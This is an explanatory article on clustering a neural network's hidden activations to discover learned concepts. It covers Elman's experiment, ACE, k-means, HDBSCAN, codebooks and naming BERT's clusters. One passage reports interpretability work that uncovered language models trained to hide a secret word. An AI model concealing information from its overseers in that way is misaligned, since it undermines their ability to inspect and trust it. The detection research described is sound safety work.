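# Finding concepts by clustering a neural network's hidden activations, and assigning ambiguous inputs to more than one

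## What does it mean to find a concept in a network's activations?

Clustering hidden activations is a way to find out which concepts a trained neural network has learned. A researcher runs many inputs through the network and records the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each. An algorithm then groups the records that lie close to each other, and someone names each group after what its members share, for example "past-tense verbs" or "wheels". The researcher doesn't need a list of concepts beforehand. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained networks.

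### Layers and activations

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps until the final output is close to the right answers. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Nobody specifies what their numbers should represent, so training produces whatever recoding of the input helps the network get the output right.

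An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, write it as z = Φ(x), where x might be an image and Φ the first ten layers of an image classifier. A layer with 150 units produces 150 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in 150-dimensional space. Language models produce a separate activation for each word or word fragment, and many image networks produce one for each patch of the picture. A cluster is a group of activations that an algorithm puts together because they lie close together in this space, and its centroid is their mean.

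The coordinates of an activation usually can't be read one at a time, with one number for wheels and another for fur. Squires and Ravikumar note that a single coordinate typically mixes several features that people would keep apart. Such a unit is usually called polysemantic. Researchers therefore compare whole activations.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of work on image networks, defines a concept as a notion that can be described in natural language and used to label an image or part of one, such as a scene, object, body part, material or colour. In clustering, the concept is the property that people recognise in the members of a cluster, and they name it only after the algorithm has finished.

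### Why inputs that the network treats alike lie close together

The output layer computes weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so two inputs with nearly equal activations get nearly equal outputs. Training can therefore make a network give two inputs the same answer by moving their activations closer together. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes an extreme case of this in image classifiers. When training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training data, the activations of each class move towards the class mean until the variation within the class is negligible.

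A language model has no such classes. It learns to predict the next word, and here the words that can follow do the pulling. In models trained on simple stories, *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reports closely aligned vectors for contexts with similar sets of likely next words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give the mathematics for an idealised model. Take a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Write 1 where the word follows that context somewhere in the training text and 0 where it never does, then subtract from each column its average. Call the result S̃ and factor it as

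S̃ = UΣVᵀ,

the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and ranks them by size. After long training, the word vectors point approximately along the rows of UΣ^½ and the context vectors along the columns of Σ^½Vᵀ, up to a shared rotation. The network never builds the table. But two words that follow exactly the same contexts have identical rows in it, and so end up in the same place.

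Zhao and Thrampoulidis then ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the largest of these patterns for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Some clusters were easy to name: past-tense verbs and proper names in children's stories, and numbers and conjunctions in Wikipedia text. The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. This is rarely true in practice, so the theory explains the general tendency better than it predicts how any particular model will behave.

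"Alike" here means alike for the task, which can leave out similarities we care about. In a fully collapsed classifier, the class means in the last layer are all equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs, and clustering that layer would only return the training labels. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) observed this in a toy language in *Structure Before Collapse*. Each of 800 inputs named a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, and the network had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels made "red circle" closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Even so, by about the 30th pass through the data, inputs that shared a colour or a shape lay closer together. By the 10,000th pass, the largest model had mostly lost this structure in its last layer, though it can stay visible in earlier ones. Small synthetic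 languages are weak evidence about large models, but this result is a good reason not to look only at the last layer.

### Elman's experiment

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) is the classic demonstration that clusters of activations can match human categories. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already clustered the hidden activations of a network of Elman's design, trained on strings from an artificial grammar. Elman trained his network on input closer to English.

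Elman's network was recurrent. It read one word at a time, and along with each word the hidden layer received a copy of its own previous activation, so its 150 units responded to both the current word and a trace of what came before. For training text, Elman had a program fill in templates such as "human, verb of destruction, fragile thing" (*woman smash plate*). It produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, which he joined into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words. Each word entered the network as 31 binary digits with a single 1, in a different position for every word, so the code for *cat* was no more similar to the code for *dog* than to the code for *smash*. Elman trained the network to predict the next word, using six passes through the stream.

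The exact next word in such text can't be predicted, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the true frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean the proportions matched perfectly. He then froze the weights, ran the text through again and saved the activation for every word in its context. He averaged the activations for each word, which gave 29 vectors, and clustered these hierarchically. Hierarchical clustering joins the most similar items first, then joins the groups, to produce a tree.

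The tree had one branch for verbs and another for nouns. The verbs were divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns were divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns were divided into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups for food and breakable things. The word codes didn't contain these categories and no one had given them to the network, so it could learn them only from the order of the words.

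Elman credits Tony Plate, in a footnote, with pointing out a problem with averaging activations. Each activation carries a trace of the preceding words, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so the mean activation for *boy* over all its contexts will resemble the mean for *girl* even if the network has learned nothing. Elman therefore repeated the analysis on every occurrence without averaging. The upper part of the tree came out the same, and no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch. This addresses the averaging problem but doesn't show how much of the tree an untrained network would have produced.

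A further test shows how much context matters. Elman replaced *man* in 10,000 new sentences with an invented word, *zog*, whose code had not appeared in training. With the weights still frozen, *zog* occupied the same position in the tree that *man* had.

Elman called the hierarchy "soft". Some categories lie far apart, but others share properties and have less distinct boundaries, and a word's membership can be marginal. He also stressed that the network had no access to the content of the categories, since nothing connected its words to the world. A human reader labeled the branches "noun" and "animate".

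### Searching with labels and without

Elman's approach is unsupervised: the researcher clusters the activations and then looks for concepts in the clusters. The supervised alternative starts from a concept. To test whether an image network represents stripes, for example, the researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records a layer's activations for each picture, and fits a simple detector that separates the two sets. If the detector also works on new pictures, the layer carries information about stripes. The vector that represents the concept is called a concept activation vector. Schwalbe contrasts this approach with "mining" concepts, as in a method that clusters the activations of image segments and uses the centre of each cluster as the vector for a concept.

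Labels allow a direct test, but only of concepts that somebody thought to label. Clustering can find things nobody was looking for, but researchers then have to interpret the clusters, some of which may have no sensible name. For example, Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, clustered the activations of 21 language models, each trained to hide a secret word, and compared the clusters with those of the original model. In 19 of the 21, she found new clusters whose associated words were related to the secret. She already knew the secrets, which made these clusters much easier to recognize.

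Clusters built without labels can detect concepts almost as accurately as detectors fitted to labelled texts. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, Rumbelow reports a score of 0.946 for detectors fitted to 144 labelled texts per concept, and 0.937 for clusters, with the labelled texts used only to pick the best cluster. (The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) However, the benchmark took its concepts from descriptions of features that another unsupervised method had already found, so it excludes concepts that such methods miss.

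### Regions and directions

Clustering treats a concept as a region of the activation space, and an activation has the concept if it falls inside that region. The main alternative treats a concept as a direction in the space, along which an activation can extend a long way, a little or not at all. Directions can be added together. If one direction represents dogs and another represents bicycles, the activation for a photograph of both might be roughly three steps along the first plus two along the second.

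Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding directions. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, here the activations of the network under study. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a long list of numbers fᵢ, called features. Its second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where b is a constant offset. In its simplest form, training minimises

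‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises any use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. As a result, only a very small fraction of the features are above zero for most inputs, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single concept, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes work from 2024, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The literature has grown quickly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 studies on language alone, and assesses separately whether features are readable and whether they reflect the model's mechanism.

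The two pictures differ on mixtures. Rumbelow says explicitly that an activation's being near both region A and region B does not split it into A plus B. Its nearness to them doesn't show how to rebuild it from parts. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) object that single directions suit only concepts that lie along a line. They cite earlier evidence that activations cluster by meaning rather than filling the space evenly. In their maps of two language models, a broad concept such as emotions spreads over several neighbouring regions. Their method combines the two pictures by describing an activation as its region's centroid plus a few directions of variation around it.

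The difference between regions and directions is also smaller than it sounds. Rumbelow subtracts a common centre from all activations, scales them to length one and compares them by angle. Her regions are therefore patches on a sphere, and each patch is a set of similar directions.

### One cluster, shares, or several clusters

Activations can be assigned to clusters in three ways. Under hard assignment, each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, as in Rumbelow's method. Under soft assignment, it has a degree of membership in every cluster, and the degrees usually sum to one. Shafran and colleagues use such degrees, which statisticians call responsibilities. Multi-label assignment makes a separate decision for each cluster, so an activation can belong to several or to none. Zhao and colleagues' colours and shapes need multi-label assignment, because a red circle is both fully red and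 fully a circle.

Two pictures show the difference: a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, and a blurred handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Suppose each picture has one activation, and there are clusters for dogs, bicycles, 4s and 9s. The numbers below are invented.

| Assignment | Dog beside a bicycle | Blurred digit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | dog | 4 |
| Soft | dog 0.5, bicycle 0.5 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 |
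| Multi-label | dog 0.95, bicycle 0.95 | 4: 0.5, 9: 0.5 |

Hard assignment gives each image only one label, so it leaves out the bicycle in the photograph and hides the doubt about the digit. Soft assignment keeps both labels, but it gives the two images the same pair of numbers even though they are ambiguous in different ways. Both labels are correct for the photograph, which shows a dog and a bicycle, while the digit is either a 4 or a 9 and the image doesn't reveal which. A sharper image would settle the digit, but both labels would still apply to the photograph. Separate scores for each label can express this difference, as long as nobody rounds them to yes or no too early. With a cut-off at one half, the digit comes out as both a 4 and a 9, or as neither.

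## How are activations turned into clusters?

Before clustering, a researcher has to pick a layer and decide what counts as one item, such as a whole image, a piece of an image, or a word. The saved activations usually need to be rescaled and sometimes compressed to fewer dimensions. After clustering, the researcher discards clusters that look accidental. No single set of choices works everywhere, and different choices produce different concepts from the same network.

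### ACE, an early example

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues applied all of these steps to an image classifier in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). The classifier was Inception-V3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method, ACE, explains one class at a time, such as "police van".

For each of 100 classes, they took 50 photographs and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces ranged from bits of texture to whole objects. This gave 7,250 segments per class. They enlarged each segment to the network's normal input size, ran it through the network by itself, and saved the activation from a late layer called "mixed_8". Then they sorted the activations into 25 clusters with k-means, described below.

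Next they trimmed each cluster to the 40 segments closest to its centre. They kept a cluster if its segments came from more than half of the photographs, if it had more than 100 segments, or if it had more than 50 segments from over a quarter of the photographs. These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since none has more than 40 segments afterwards. The rule removes, for example, a cluster of near-identical grass patches from a single photograph, which has little to do with police vans.

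Finally, Ghorbani and colleagues ranked the remaining clusters by importance. A cluster's score is the share of the class's images for which nudging the activation towards the cluster's concept makes the class more likely. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. They checked 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48.

In another test of ACE, 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts people had labelled by hand. So the clusters look coherent, at least near their centres. The test doesn't cover segments further out, because ACE had already kept only the 40 most central ones in each cluster.

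### Which layer to use

Ghorbani and colleagues chose "mixed_8" as a compromise, because distances between activations track colour and texture better in earlier layers and objects better in later ones. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) followed a photograph of a moving van through another image classifier, ResNet-50. The photograph belonged to a cluster they called "objects in nature" in an earlier layer, a cluster of vehicles in a later layer, and a cluster of moving vans in the output layer.

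The researchers found fewer clusters in early layers, and these were harder to interpret. They suggest this is because photographs rarely share the same combination of low-level features. For example, two pictures of dogs can differ in their outlines, fur and background colours.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) clustered the activations in every layer of three image networks and found a different pattern. The number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background. The two results are compatible because Bäuerle and colleagues clustered whole images from all classes together, while Kowal and colleagues clustered pieces of images from one class. Images of one class lie close together in the final layer, so there is little left to divide.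 The number of concepts found in a layer therefore depends on the clustering procedure as well as the network.

Clustering several layers can also show where a mistake begins. Kowal and colleagues measured how strongly each concept contributes to concepts in later layers, and used the resulting map to study an image of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had misclassified as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebar were closest to tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four layers onwards, the folding hood and background were closer to rickshaw concepts. Mapping four layers took 15 minutes on average, and mapping all layers took 36 hours.

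### What counts as one item

The simplest approach is to cluster whole inputs, using one activation per image. Bäuerle and colleagues did this, so each image could belong to only one cluster per layer. Cutting images into segments lets different parts of an image belong to different clusters, but it requires choosing where to cut.

ACE divides images into segments by colour, before the network is involved. Kowal and colleagues object that this ignores how much of the image each layer responds to. They start at the last layer, where the network has an activation for each position in the image, and group positions with similar activations into segments. They then subdivide each segment using the activations of the layer before, and continue back through the earlier layers. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups, sets the number of segments at each step. In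 ResNet-50, the average segment covered 4% of the image in the first of the four layers and 48% in the last. ACE's segments stayed at about 2% throughout.

Both methods then run each segment through the network with the rest of the image blanked out, so that the surroundings can't affect the activation. But the network was trained on complete photographs, so a wheel on a blank background may produce a different activation from the same wheel on a truck.

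The clusters also depend on which images are used. Because ACE handles one class at a time, it can find the same concept in two classes without connecting them. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, ran ACE on each class and then clustered the concepts across classes. This grouped the white fur of white wolves with that of Samoyed dogs, a likely source of confusion between the two.

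*Clustering for Explainability*, by Lambert, Soni and colleagues, clusters units using a single image. Each of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer produces an 8 × 8 map of where it responds, and the method groups units with similar maps. The groups pick out regions such as the cab and container of a garbage truck. Lambert, Soni and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show whether a second truck would give the same groups.

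For language models, the unit clustered is usually a token, a word or word fragment in its context. Common words would dominate the data if every occurrence were included. In a comparison described below, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) left out tokens that occurred fewer than five times and sampled 20 occurrences of each of the others.

### Making the activations comparable

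In an image network, a convolutional layer computes each feature at every position in the image, so each unit produces a grid of numbers. Researchers usually replace each grid with its average before clustering, because the full grids would differ between a dog on the left and the same dog on the right. This averaging is called pooling.

Bäuerle and colleagues compared several ways of summarizing each unit's activations and found that the choice changes the clusters. In an early layer of Inception-V3, using each unit's maximum grouped pictures that had an artificial white background with pictures that only had bright areas. Using the average separated the white-background pictures from the others but split them across three clusters. Using the average and the standard deviation together put most of them in one cluster.

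Units also differ in scale. If one ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1, the first dominates the distance between activations, although later layers may give both the same weight. Bäuerle and colleagues divide each unit's value by the largest absolute value it reaches on any input:

â = a / max |a|.

Zero stays zero, which they want because zero means the feature is absent. But one extreme input can shrink all the other values of that unit. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead subtract the unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation. With language models, researchers often care more about direction than size, so they may centre the activation vectors and scale each to length one, as Rumbelow does.

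An activation can have thousands of dimensions. In so many dimensions, the distances between points tend to become similar, which makes crowded regions hard to detect. Principal component analysis (PCA) addresses this by keeping only the few directions along which the activations vary most. UMAP, a nonlinear alternative, is designed to preserve which points are neighbours.

Neither applying UMAP before clustering nor clustering raw activations is a safe default. Tuononen and colleagues got erratic results with UMAP. A few settings placed nearly every item in a cluster, but UMAP generally increased the number left out. When they clustered raw activations, without pooling or rescaling, their algorithm assigned nothing to any cluster.

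### K-means

K-means requires the number of clusters, K, in advance. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the activations and their centroids,

Σₖ Σ_{x ∈ Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²,

where Cₖ is the k-th cluster and μₖ its centroid. The algorithm starts from K centres, often chosen at random. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total, so the process always ends, though sometimes in a poor arrangement. Researchers therefore run it from several starting points.

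In each round, k-means compares every activation with K centres, so for a fixed K the computation grows only in proportion to the number of activations. This makes it one of the clustering methods that need the least computation.

K-means always places the border between two clusters halfway between their centres. This suits round clusters of similar width, but it will cut a long, curved cluster into pieces. K-means also assigns every activation to a cluster, including those that resemble nothing else. ACE trims its clusters partly to correct for this.

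### Agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion

Agglomerative clustering is the bottom-up merging that produced Elman's tree of words. Under Ward's criterion, each step merges the two clusters A and B whose merger adds least to the k-means total. The increase is

Δ(A, B) = |A||B| / (|A| + |B|) · ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²,

where |A| is the number of activations in A. Ward's criterion therefore also favours compact, round clusters.

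Agglomerative clustering produces a tree, which a researcher can cut near the top for a few broad concepts or further down for many narrow ones. The tree also shows which narrow concepts belong to which broad one. Schwalbe cites Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which applies agglomerative clustering to an image network's last hidden layer to get a hierarchy of concepts. One drawback is that the algorithm never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

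The main problem is memory, because standard implementations store the distance between every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that is about 20 billion distances, or 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN, short for hierarchical density-based spatial clustering, looks for crowded regions with emptier space between them. It first measures how isolated each activation x is by its distance c(x) to its m-th nearest neighbour, where m is a small number such as five. Then it defines the distance between two activations as

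d(x, y) = max{c(x), c(y), ‖x − y‖},

which pushes isolated points away from everything else.

Next, it links all the activations into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then cuts the links from longest to shortest. Each cut splits a group in two. If one part is smaller than a minimum size set by the researcher, its members drop out as noise and the rest stays together as the same cluster. If both parts are large enough, they become separate clusters, which may split again later.

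The researcher must then decide which clusters in this hierarchy to keep. "Leaf" selection keeps the ones that never split again, which tend to be small and uniform. "Excess of mass" selection prefers clusters that hold together over a wide range of densities. It scores a cluster C by

Σ_{x ∈ C} (λₓ − λ_C),

where λ is one divided by the length of the link being cut, λ_C is its value when the cluster first appears, and λₓ its value when x leaves the cluster. It then keeps the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

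HDBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, as long as sparser regions separate them. It usually assigns each activation to one cluster or none, though it can also produce soft memberships, which give an activation a degree of membership in each cluster. A simple implementation compares all pairs of activations. Faster versions skip many of these comparisons, but they can skip fewer as the number of dimensions grows.

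To compare the three algorithms, suppose seven one-dimensional activations have the values 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30. With K = 2, k-means puts 30 in its own cluster and the other six values in the second, which gives a total squared distance to the cluster means of 125.5. Grouping 30 with 10, 11 and 12 instead would raise the total to 274.75. Ward's criterion produces the same two clusters as k-means. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of three finds {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12} and leaves 30 unassigned. K-means can also find those two groups with K = 3, but it still gives 30 its own cluster.

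### When most activations fit no cluster

Bäuerle and colleagues rejected k-means because it needs the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains. They used HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five and leaf selection, which took about an hour per layer for the large networks. Some clusters were informative, such as separate ones for 1s that lean left, lean right or stand upright in the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits. Another, in a later version of ResNet-50, contained people holding fish. Almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one, so the network may have learned to recognize the person along with the fish.

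However, they didn't report how many images belonged to no cluster. Tuononen and colleagues couldn't find a public copy of the code, so they rebuilt the method and counted these images. On ResNet-50, with up to 12,832 ImageNet photographs, HDBSCAN left out 73–95% of them at the recommended settings, so the resulting concepts describe only a minority of the images. Excess of mass selection and a smaller minimum cluster size both reduced the number left out.

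Tuononen and colleagues were mainly interested in a different network, DeepRx, which estimates the transmitted bits from noisy radio signals. For this network, the recommended settings left out 59–97% of the samples, and the share grew as they added data. When they tuned the settings to include as many samples as possible, nearly all fell into one large cluster, and measures of cluster quality stayed close to zero.

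A two-dimensional UMAP plot suggests why. The activations formed a continuous band, ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. Conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise, so this is plausible behaviour for the network. UMAP can distort data, as the paper acknowledges, but the cluster quality scores don't depend on the plot and are consistent with it.

This is a good reason to try HDBSCAN even if one prefers k-means. With K = 5, k-means would have cut the band into five pieces. Someone could have named them "very noisy", "noisy" and so on, without being able to tell from the output that the borders were arbitrary.

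Tuononen and colleagues also changed how the method summarizes activations. Instead of averaging each unit's grid, they described the distribution of its values at ten points and compared these distributions using a distance designed for probabilities. This didn't solve the problem of unclustered samples at the recommended settings, but it helped detect unfamiliar signals in a test with excess of mass selection. The original method assigned 15.6% of the unfamiliar signals to a cluster, while the new one assigned only two signals. The new method also accepted fewer familiar signals (79.0% against 91.8%), so part of the gain comes from being stricter overall. The test included only one kind of unfamiliar signal.

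### A learned codebook

Yu and colleagues wanted clusters as coherent as those of hierarchical clustering, without its memory cost. Their method learns a codebook, a list of 400 vectors that play the role of centres. As in a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns each activation h into a vector z and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation. Here, however, the decoder receives only e, the codebook vector nearest to z. With ĥ for the rebuilt activation, training minimises

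‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z − e‖²,

with β = 0.25. The first term makes the codebook preserve information about the activations. The second keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook vectors. The language model under study doesn't change.

The codebook vectors follow a running average of the outputs assigned to them, much as k-means moves its centres. When a code goes unused for too long, the method moves it to an output that the codebook fits badly. Each token gets exactly one code, and after training, the average of all outputs with the same code represents the concept. The method resembles k-means in a learned space, run in small batches so that the full dataset never has to be in memory at once.

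Yu and colleagues compared the codebook with k-means and with LACOAT, an earlier method that uses agglomerative clustering. They used 12 combinations of three tasks (film review sentiment, toxic comments and news topics) and four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B). All the activations came from each model's last layer.

They tested quality in two ways. The first takes the activation from which the model makes its decision and removes the part that points along the concept's vector v:

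h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v.

A larger change in the model's confidence suggests that the concept matters more to the decision. In the second, three language models ranked the methods' explanations for 50 inputs per combination. Yu and colleagues measured time and memory separately, using up to 500,000 tokens from the film reviews.

| | Codebook | K-means | Agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 min (500,000 tokens) | 7 min (500,000 tokens) | 3.5 hours (100,000 tokens) |
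| Peak memory | 2.5 GB (500,000 tokens) | 17.5 GB (500,000 tokens) | 229 GB (200,000 tokens) |
| Mean change in confidence | 0.339 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| Ranked best by language models | 8 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

(The third row averages the results that Yu and colleagues published for the 12 combinations.)

Agglomerative clustering is clearly unsuitable at this scale because it failed beyond 200,000 tokens. The memory figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover graphics card memory for the first two methods and ordinary memory for the third, but the gap is too large for that to matter. The codebook uses less memory than k-means but takes slightly longer.

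The evidence on quality is weaker. The codebook produced the largest change in confidence in seven of the 12 combinations, and k-means did in the other five. About two thirds of the codebook's average lead over k-means comes from one combination, BERT on news topics, where the codebook scored 0.749 and k-means 0.504. Without that combination, the codebook averages 0.302 and k-means 0.291. The codebook's advantage is more consistent on Llama and Qwen, where it came first in five of six combinations. On toxic comments with Llama, for example, it scored 0.123 and k-means 0.050.

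Some of the close results could change with minor settings. On news topics with Qwen, the codebook scored 0.195 and k-means 0.203, but the codebook scored 0.226 when Yu and colleagues started it from random vectors instead of widely spaced ones.

### How many clusters?

Researchers can't choose the number of clusters, K, by minimizing the k-means total, which is the sum of squared distances between activations and their cluster centers. The lowest achievable total never rises as K grows, and it reaches zero when every activation has its own cluster. Researchers therefore need another criterion, and they often just try a few values.

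Ghorbani and colleagues reported their best results with K = 25 clusters. They had also tried affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters automatically, but it typically produced 30 to 70, which they then had to merge. Even with K = 25, ACE sometimes split what people would call one concept. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high importance. The researchers couldn't say whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether they should have merged the three clusters. K is hard to choose because judging whether there are too many clusters requires a reference, and human categories may be the wrong one.

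The number of clusters can also be chosen by measuring how much the clusters affect the network's output. Yu and colleagues tried codebooks of 200, 400 and 800 vectors with RoBERTa on news topics. Removing the assigned concept changed 82%, 88% and 79% of the predictions, respectively. This favours 400, the number also used in the earlier work on agglomerative clustering, but they compared the sizes on only one model and task.

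Another option is to measure how well the clusters separate. Lambert and colleagues calculated the silhouette score, for which higher is better, and found that it fell from 0.75 with three clusters to 0.52 with nine. This seems to favour fewer clusters, but part of the drop may be due to added dimensions, because they had first used PCA to compress the data to one dimension fewer than the number of clusters. When they instead clustered units by the position of their strongest response, the score rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. They chose five clusters and call the choice arbitrary.

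The silhouette score can mislead when comparing algorithms because it rewards compact, well-separated clusters, which is close to what k-means optimises. With five clusters, k-means scored 0.64, two hierarchical methods scored 0.61 and 0.62, and a Gaussian mixture model, which allows stretched clusters, scored −0.03, but this ranking doesn't show that k-means found better concepts.

Kowal and colleagues run k-means with a large number of clusters and then prune the noisy ones, so the final number depends on the pruning rule.

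HDBSCAN doesn't require a preset number of clusters, but the minimum cluster size, the selection rule and the amount of data all affect how many it finds. Bäuerle and colleagues generally found more and finer clusters as they added images, because rare combinations then had enough members to form a cluster. The choice of images also matters. In the same small classifier, they found a cluster of night-time pictures when they used the training images but not when they used the test images.

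## How do clusters get their names, and how are the names checked?

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups. Cluster 417 might contain *9.6*, *2.4* and *11.3*, and nothing in the output indicates whether these are decimals in general, percentages or prices. A person or another program has to work that out from examples, and can get it wrong even when the clustering is good. A name can be too broad, or fit only the typical members.

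The simplest method is for people to name a cluster after looking at the members closest to its centroid, or at a word cloud in which more frequent words are larger. Researchers can also compare clusters with existing categories, such as parts of speech. More recently, they have asked language models to name the clusters.

### Naming the clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) used both human annotators and existing categories on clusters from the same 12-layer language model, BERT. They ran 250,000 sentences of news text, about 5 million words, through the model. To fit the clustering in memory, they dropped grammatical words such as *the*, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 word occurrences. Rare words are often surnames, place names and figures, which probably explains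 why so many of the clusters were groups of names.

They clustered each layer's activations into 1,000 groups with Ward's criterion. They picked that number by hand, because the silhouette score gave unreliable results.

Three annotators then looked at 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer. For each one, they saw a word cloud and the sentences the words came from, decided whether the cluster was meaningful, and named it if it was. They found 243 of the clusters (87%) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring clusters in the tree (76%) would still make sense if merged. For example, clusters of American rock bands and British rock bands could be merged into one of rock bands.

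A cluster could receive several labels if its members shared several properties. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, would get labels for nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. The annotators produced 174 different labels, of which 152 concerned meaning.

Some clusters were more specific than any standard category. BERT's activations separated decimals used as percentages from those used for sums of money, and the two clusters were neighbours in the tree. Another cluster combined *Moms*, *Granny* and *Aunt* with *housekeeper*, *Maid* and *Nanny*. It included a use of "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that didn't mention women. A predefined list of categories would be unlikely to include this one, and it suggests a bias that the network probably learned from its training text.

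### Matching clusters to known categories

Dalvi and colleagues also tried to name all 1,000 clusters automatically. They counted a cluster C as a match for a category H if at least 90% of its tokens belonged to the category:

|C ∩ H| / |C| ≥ 0.9.

The results for the last layer were as follows. A cluster can match several categories, so the numbers can't be added up.

| Category | Clusters matched, out of 1,000 |
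|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| How the word combines with its neighbours (CCG tags) | 87 |
| Type of phrase | 63 |
| WordNet, a database of word meanings | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word categories | 15 |
| Shared suffix | 5 |

When they merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned the broad classes without strictly following the fine ones. But part of the increase is automatic, because broader categories are easier to match. A category that covered 90% of all tokens would match about half of all clusters even if the clusters were drawn at random. Testing random groups of the same sizes as the clusters would show how much of the match rate comes from this effect.

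The exact threshold may matter less than the categories. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rule to CodeBERT, a model of programming languages, using categories from a code parser. Of 350 clusters, 332 matched at a threshold of 85%, 328 at 90% and 314 at 95%. These rates are much higher than BERT's, perhaps because a parser can assign a grammatical type to every piece of code, while news text contains many names that differ mainly in meaning.

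Human annotation was too expensive to repeat for every layer of BERT, so Dalvi and colleagues compared the layers by matching clusters to categories automatically. They plotted each category relative to its own peak. Clusters based on shared letters were most common in the embedding layer, where the network has looked up each word but hasn't yet combined it with its context, and became rarer in later layers. Clusters based on suffixes peaked in the lower-middle layers. Parts of speech and other grammatical categories appeared mainly in the middle and higher layers, and clusters of sentence-initial words appeared only in the last ones.

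The lower layers seem to group words by spelling and dictionary meaning, and the higher layers by their role in the sentence. The paper instead summarises the pattern as surface features in the lower layers and semantic relations in the higher ones. But matches with WordNet, which groups words by meaning, were also highest in the embedding layer and fell after the middle of the network. The broad pattern was similar in two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet.

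Dalvi and colleagues sort the unmatched clusters into three kinds, but don't count them:

- **Combinations of known categories.** One cluster mixed several verb forms, so no single form reached 90%, but "verb" would describe it well. Another mixed singular and plural nouns for food and plants.
- **Meaningful clusters that no list covers.** Their example is a cluster of compound words.
- **Clusters nobody could interpret.** BERT may still group these words for a reason that people don't recognise.

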